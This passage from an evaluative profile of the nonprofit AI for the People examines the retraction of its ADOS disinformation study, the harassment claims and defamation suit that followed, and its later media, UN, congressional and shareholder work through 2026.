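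They held firm on other points. They said they had tried to map the ADOS network but gave up because lists of followers included journalists and politicians who did not support the movement. Desmarais had instead sampled accounts that used ADOS terms themselves. The objection is fair for follower lists, but his sample would not include people who merely followed an ADOS leader, though it could still include persistent critics.

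They also "vigorously" defended their reading of "borders matter". They argued that Black audiences would recognize the allusion at once, and most of the team were themselves descendants of people enslaved in the United States. They warned that demanding proof of intent lets people who use coded language deny what they mean. This is a real difficulty in studying such language, but the authors admitted they had not checked how Black readers understood the tweet, which could have supported their reading without proving what Carnell intended.

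### The retraction and Nkonde's objections

On 9 December 2021 the journal told Nkonde that it would retract the article. She asked it to reconsider in a letter dated 15 December, which she said represented only her own views. She argued that the journal shared responsibility for any errors because the article had passed peer review. She said the authors had answered the reviewers promptly and offered to improve the work, but had heard nothing until the decision. She accused the journal of yielding to a coordinated campaign and warned that the retraction could end the careers of Black women scholars. She also wrote that Black-led groups around Philadelphia had used the work and had effectively defeated ADOS's calls to boycott the election.

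The journal went ahead with the retraction on 20 December. In its retraction note, the HKS Misinformation Review (2021) wrote that some of the main conclusions "cannot be considered reliable or valid" and that the authors had "conceded several of the defects". It also called the outcome a failure of its own editorial process and promised to examine its procedures.

Nkonde's complaint about peer review is partly right, and the journal agreed with much of it. The reviewers found most of the problems in the article itself, so an editor could have caught them before publication. Her statement that peer review took six months is harder to accept, at least for the period before publication, because the article appeared less than four months after the data ended on 30 September 2020.

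She was also right that the authors never got to publish a corrected version, although they had a chance to answer both reviews. The journal could have chosen a milder remedy. It wrote in its note that the external review had found the study below professional standards of validity and reliability, but Desmarais's own recommendation was less severe. Had he reviewed the paper before publication, he would have told the authors to drop the quantitative analysis and focus on the selected tweets. That change would have removed the support for the claims about COVID-19 and Boseman and left the readings of tweets that Abrahams had found unsubstantiated. Since so little of the article would have remained, retracting it was defensible.

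The Philadelphia claim is the weakest part of the letter. Nkonde and colleagues had left the campaign's results to future work and given no figures for its reach or its effect on voting. ADOS's founders also had not called for a boycott of the whole election, and they encouraged down-ballot voting. The campaign may have helped voters, but Nkonde's letter cannot establish that without an evaluation.

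### Harassment and the lawsuit

In their response, Nkonde and her co-authors said that ADOS members began a "targeted networked" attack on them, their institutions and their funders in early July 2021. They described the attack as part of a longer pattern of attacks on Black journalists and researchers. However, one of their examples, a petition asking the television host Joy Reid for an apology, is ordinary public criticism.

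Harassment would be wrong whether or not the study was sound. It might explain why the journal re-examined this article and not others, but it cannot explain the share of tweets that mentioned Boseman, or why the authors left out a condolence tweet that was in their own data. The authors conceded that the study had important flaws.

The Oxford Internet Institute's biography of Nkonde omits this distinction. It attributes the retraction to online harassment by "a far right group" and mentions neither review. "Far right" is a poor description of ADOS, which seeks reparations and encouraged votes for Democrats in lower offices, even though critics such as Aiwuyor compare its position on immigration to that of white supremacists. In the article, Nkonde and colleagues called ADOS "nativist and populist".

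The retraction did not satisfy the founders of ADOS. Moore said it "does not fix the reputation damage done" and that Nkonde, Harvard and the Shorenstein Center owed them apologies, according to EURweb's *Harvard School Retracts Paper Attacking ADOS and Its Leadership*. Carnell said the retracted article had hurt the movement just as it was winning mainstream attention.

In July 2022 the two founders sued Harvard, MoveOn and the authors for defamation, The Harvard Crimson reported. They also sought damages for negligent publication and emotional distress, according to The College Fix's *Harvard 'misinformation' journal sued for defamation, false statements*. They complained, among other things, that the authors had called it "natural to suspect" Russian support for ADOS without giving evidence of any. The parties settled in May 2023, according to court records cited by The College Fix.

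## Media work, policy advice and shareholder activism, 2020 to 2026

Alongside AFP's study of ADOS, Nkonde worked on media projects, joined a TikTok advisory council, took part in United Nations discussions and went back to Capitol Hill, which AFP had given up on when the pandemic began. According to two of her biographies, AFP also became a shareholder activist in 2025. Congressional and company documents confirm some of this work. For much of the rest, the only evidence is a line in a biography, and it is hard to trace any result to AFP.

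### Media and public education

In 2020, AFP expected policy to follow art, but one of Nkonde's first projects was more practical. As a faculty fellow at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study in 2020–21, she planned a "Facial Recognition Tool Kit" for Black advocates and other advocates of color. The tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers had relied on data scientists to explain the technology's errors, and a guide could have given other groups the same explanation. Nkonde does not appear to have published it.

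In 2021 Nkonde won a New York Emmy, a regional television award, for her storytelling in a news segment on facial recognition, according to the biography she supplied to Congress. The award went to Nkonde and is not evidence that AI for the People made the segment.

Most of the other media work consists of Nkonde talking to journalists. The Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies lists 13 media appearances between May 2020 and May 2021, in outlets including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and CBC News. Five were in June 2020, just after the police killing of George Floyd, when reporters were probably looking for people who could discuss race and police technology. A conference biography describes her as a columnist for the website of Ms. magazine. This work made Nkonde better known, but it is commentary rather than the film, music and art that AFP had promised. The Philadelphia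 voting campaign is still the clearest case of AFP helping to make content with local media makers.

In 2022, Nkonde began developing partnerships with historically Black colleges and universities to diversify the field of AI ethics, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. This fits her earlier complaint about how few Black technologists worked in US nonprofits. The institute doesn't name the colleges or say how many students were involved, so it is unclear whether the partnerships went beyond a few conversations.

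### TikTok and the United Nations

TikTok set up its US Content Advisory Council in March 2020 to get outside advice on its content moderation rules and how it enforces them. Pappas (2020), in *Introducing the TikTok Content Advisory Council*, asked members for "unvarnished views" on subjects including child safety, hate speech, misinformation and bullying. The council's first meeting was to cover misinformation and election interference.

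Nkonde was not one of the council's seven founding members, but Pappas, who ran TikTok's US business, planned to expand it to about a dozen. By January 2021 the company's *Transparency at TikTok* page listed Nkonde as a member. The listing supports the Oxford Internet Institute's statement that she joined in 2020, and means she was on the council while the journal reviewed and retracted the ADOS study.

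The council could only advise TikTok, and it did so in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Nkonde changed any of the company's rules. It is also unclear how far this was AFP's work, because TikTok appointed individuals. Nkonde also advised companies outside AFP in these years. The Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study describes her as chief executive of Opps Management, a consultancy that helped companies and nonprofits meet diversity goals.

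According to an Oxford Internet Institute biography, AFP itself joined a UN roundtable on AI in 2020 and began giving input to the "UN Business and Technology Project" in 2023. This is presumably B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on how technology companies should respect human rights.

According to the conference biography, AFP wanted a planned UN declaration on the rights of people of African descent to recognize freedom from algorithmic bias as a basic human right. This was AFP's most specific UN proposal, and it would go further than an impact assessment, which gives no rights to the people a system misjudges. In 2025 Nkonde was on the speakers' list for the fourth session of the UN's forum on people of African descent, where OHCHR introduced her as AFP's chief executive. Salzburg Global adds that AFP was due at UNESCO in Paris that June to discuss how social media algorithms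 affect Black people's access to democracy. None of these biographies mentions a UN text that adopted AFP's wording.

### The 2022 testimony

AFP's best-documented policy work is Nkonde's testimony to the House subcommittee on consumer protection on 1 March 2022. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hearing on "Holding Big Tech Accountable"* (2022) lists her as chief executive of "AI for the People U.S." This listing is much better evidence than a biography because it comes from the committee itself. The other witnesses came from Consumer Reports, the search company DuckDuckGo and Florida's state police agency.

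The subcommittee was considering five bills, including a ban on surveillance advertising and a new version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Nkonde spoke in support of the new Act, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Clarke, Wyden and Booker had announced it three weeks earlier. It covered automated systems that help make "critical decisions", such as who gets health care or a home. *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), from the Office of Representative Yvette D. Clarke, also promised new public disclosures.

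According to Worth, Nkonde "reintroduced" the bill that year, but only members of Congress can introduce bills. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) lists 40 House sponsors and no progress beyond the subcommittee that had heard Nkonde. Clarke had a few more supporters than in 2019, but the sponsors were still all Democrats.

### Did AFP's language enter H.R. 8152?

The largest policy claim made for AFP comes from the Oxford Internet Institute, which writes that the Algorithmic Accountability Act's language on building impact assessments into product design went into section 207(c) of H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022. That broad consumer privacy bill had sponsors from both parties and got much further than Clarke's bills had.

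Section 207(c) of the bill, as it appears in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), does require impact assessments. Large companies would have had to assess any algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm", first within two years of the law's passage and then every year. Developers of algorithms built to help make important decisions about people would also have had to evaluate those algorithms before use, checking their design and training data for ways to reduce harm. This second duty is the closest match to the institute's phrase about product design.

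The overlap with the 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act is in the basic idea more than the details:

| | Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2019 | H.R. 8152, section 207(c), 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must assess** | Companies under the FTC with over $50 million in revenue or data on more than a million consumers or devices, and data brokers | Companies with at least $250 million in revenue, data on more than 5 million people or devices, and sensitive data on more than 200,000. The check before release also applied to other developers |
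| **What they examine** | Accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security | Design, purpose, data, outputs, whether the algorithm is necessary and proportionate, and steps to reduce harm |
| **What follows** | The company corrects the problems it finds | The company sends the assessment to the FTC within 30 days, and may publish a summary |

H.R. 8152 was weaker in some respects. Its revenue threshold for the yearly assessment was five times as high, and it required companies to describe what they were doing about potential harm but lacked Clarke's explicit requirement to correct problems. It was stronger in banning companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, sex, religion or disability when providing goods and services, which section 207(a) would have done. Assessments would then have provided evidence of possible violations of that ban, as well as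 a way for companies to examine themselves.

It is harder to tell whether this section came from Clarke's bill, and whether AFP had anything to do with it. The timing is suggestive, since Nkonde testified less than four months before H.R. 8152 was introduced, to a subcommittee that later approved it. But the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had to list the hearings it used to develop or consider the bill, and the 1 March hearing where she testified is not on the list. Witnesses from other civil rights groups, including Color of Change and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, testified at hearings that are on the list. In explaining why the bill was needed, the committee also mentioned impact assessments that companies had already created voluntarily.

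AFP's own contribution to section 207 remains unproven, though none of this rules out an influence. Staff could have borrowed from Clarke's bill without saying so, and a committee's list of hearings is a formality. But the only remaining evidence for the claim is a resemblance between two bills, and by 2022 impact assessments had many supporters. Clarke's bill, which Nkonde had helped with, may well have helped to make the idea familiar in Congress.

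The full committee approved H.R. 8152 by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill offered new compromises on the two issues that had held up earlier privacy bills: whether to override state laws and whether to let individuals sue. The committee reported the bill to the full House only on 30 December, days before that Congress ended (U.S. House of Representatives, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, 2022). It did not become law, as Modern Action confirms, so no company carried out an assessment under section 207.

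Trellis makes a broader claim than the Oxford Internet Institute, saying that the idea has gone into "every comprehensive privacy proposal" from the committee since 2019. H.R. 8152 is one example, but a single bill doesn't show that every proposal included the idea.

Clarke and the two senators introduced another version of the original bill in September 2023, according to Vote Smart's *Booker, Wyden, Clarke Introduce Bicameral Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the version Clarke announced in September 2025 appears to be H.R. 5511. The bill's duties have become more detailed. Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments* describes a requirement to compare a new algorithm with the decision-making process it replaces, including that process's known harms. Companies would also have to record whom they consulted and how they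 used the recommendations. That could give groups like AFP a regular part in the assessments, whereas under the 2019 bill companies would have done most of the work themselves.

### Consultations in Washington, 2023–24

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed meetings to prepare senators to write AI legislation. Nkonde took part in the one on privacy and liability, according to Hope Global Forums. The same year she spoke on panels at the Congressional Black Caucus's annual conference, and in 2024 she was among the civil society leaders helping the caucus develop an AI policy platform, Trellis reports.

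Nkonde's biographies differ on how much work she did with the White House. Trellis describes one roundtable in 2024 on equity in technology policy, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists and the Kapor Foundation. The Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies refers to "a series of White House Roundtables", and Salzburg Global writes that AFP provided "consultation services" to the Biden-Harris White House. The Trellis version is the most credible because it gives the subject and the hosts. It also names the Kapor Foundation, which was funding AFP that year and which the other two accounts leave out. A funder may reasonably invite an expert it supports, but such an invitation is weaker evidence that the White House sought AFP out.

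These meetings show that people in Washington considered Nkonde worth hearing, but it is unclear what she changed. The biographies do not quote any recommendation of hers that the Senate, the caucus or the White House adopted.

### Voting shares at Microsoft and Apple

After years of asking lawmakers to regulate companies, AFP tried to influence them as a part-owner. A person or organization that owns shares in a US company can ask the other owners to vote on how it behaves. This usually works as follows:

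1. A shareholder who has held enough stock for long enough sends the company a short proposal, often asking for a report on some risk. Several can file together. In July 2025, for example, AFSC's *Unprecedented investor action demands Microsoft answer for reported involvement in Gaza genocide* (2025) announced a Microsoft proposal from at least 60 shareholders with more than $80 million in stock.
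2. The company may try to leave the proposal off the ballot. It normally asks staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, whether they would object, though an analyst at Minerva Analytics points out that it does not need their approval.
3. If the proposal survives, the company prints it in the proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will be voting on.
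4. Shareholders vote at the annual meeting or, more often, by proxy beforehand. The result is usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority.

AFP seems to have taken part in shareholder activism only as a voter. Salzburg Global reports that it used its "proxy votes" to press large AI developers to act responsibly. It says AFP voted, for example, for research into misinformation and disinformation in Microsoft's generative AI models and to protect diversity, equity and inclusion programs at Apple. The claim that AFP voted rests on this biographical profile and a shorter one from the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies, neither of which credits AFP with filing a proposal.

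Apple's shareholders rejected an anti-DEI proposal in February 2025. *Companies may be rolling back their diversity policies* (Braun and Gilman, 2025) describes several such defeats, including this one. AFP would have been in the majority.

Salzburg Global calls the Microsoft vote one of AFP's "earliest victories", which is more doubtful. AFP probably voted for a proposal from Open MIC, a nonprofit that organizes investors around technology and media issues. Open MIC asked Microsoft for an annual report on AI risks in 2023 and refiled the proposal in 2024, which suggests that it did not get what it wanted the first time. Voting for a proposal is a victory only if the proposal passes or the company acts on it. The vote also seems to have come before the year in which AFP's shareholder activism supposedly began. The profile refers to June 2025 as in the future, and Microsoft had not held its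 2025 meeting by late July, so AFP must have voted at the 2024 meeting unless someone added the passage later.

AFP's votes could hardly have affected the totals. Its assets at the end of 2022 were less than 0.4% of the combined holdings of the 60 Microsoft shareholders, who owned only a tiny part of the company. A small organization has more influence when it files a proposal or persuades large investors to support one. AFP's advice to investors in venture capital funds may have been an attempt at the latter. This would have been difficult in 2025. Mishra finds in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* that average support for AI proposals had declined, although the number of them held up that year while the number of environmental and social proposals as a whole fell sharply.

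### AFP in late 2026

AFP still exists as a charity. Charity Navigator listed it in October 2026 as a 501(c)(3) organization in Brooklyn, with a mission of using "art, film and culture" to bring racial justice into public conversations about technology. That wording dates from AFP's early years, which suggests that no one has updated the entry to include its later advisory work. The listing is also weak evidence that AFP is active, because the IRS automatically revokes a charity's status only after it fails to file for three years in a row.

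Most of Salzburg Global's profile must date from the first half of 2025, although the page gives 11 February 2026 as its update date. It describes the UNESCO meeting of June 2025 as still to come, and a new Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Clarke announced in September 2025, as only a hope. The profile is therefore good evidence that AFP was active in early 2025, but poor evidence about 2026.

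These profiles still list Nkonde as AFP's chief executive, but she has also been a visiting policy fellow at Oxford since October 2023 and is studying for a doctorate at Cambridge. Her research is close to AFP's concerns. Salzburg Global describes it as a study of how far-right narratives move from white to Black communities. But AFP depends heavily on her, so her academic work could leave it with less capacity for its own projects.

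AFP may also have run low on money. It had small reserves, and Grantable lists no grants after 2024, though later filings may add some. AFP probably continued in some form through 2025, mainly giving advice and speaking publicly. Whether it ran any programs in 2026 is uncertain. Its tax return for 2025, due by mid-November 2026 even with an extension, should show whether it still had staff, grants and program spending as it entered 2026.
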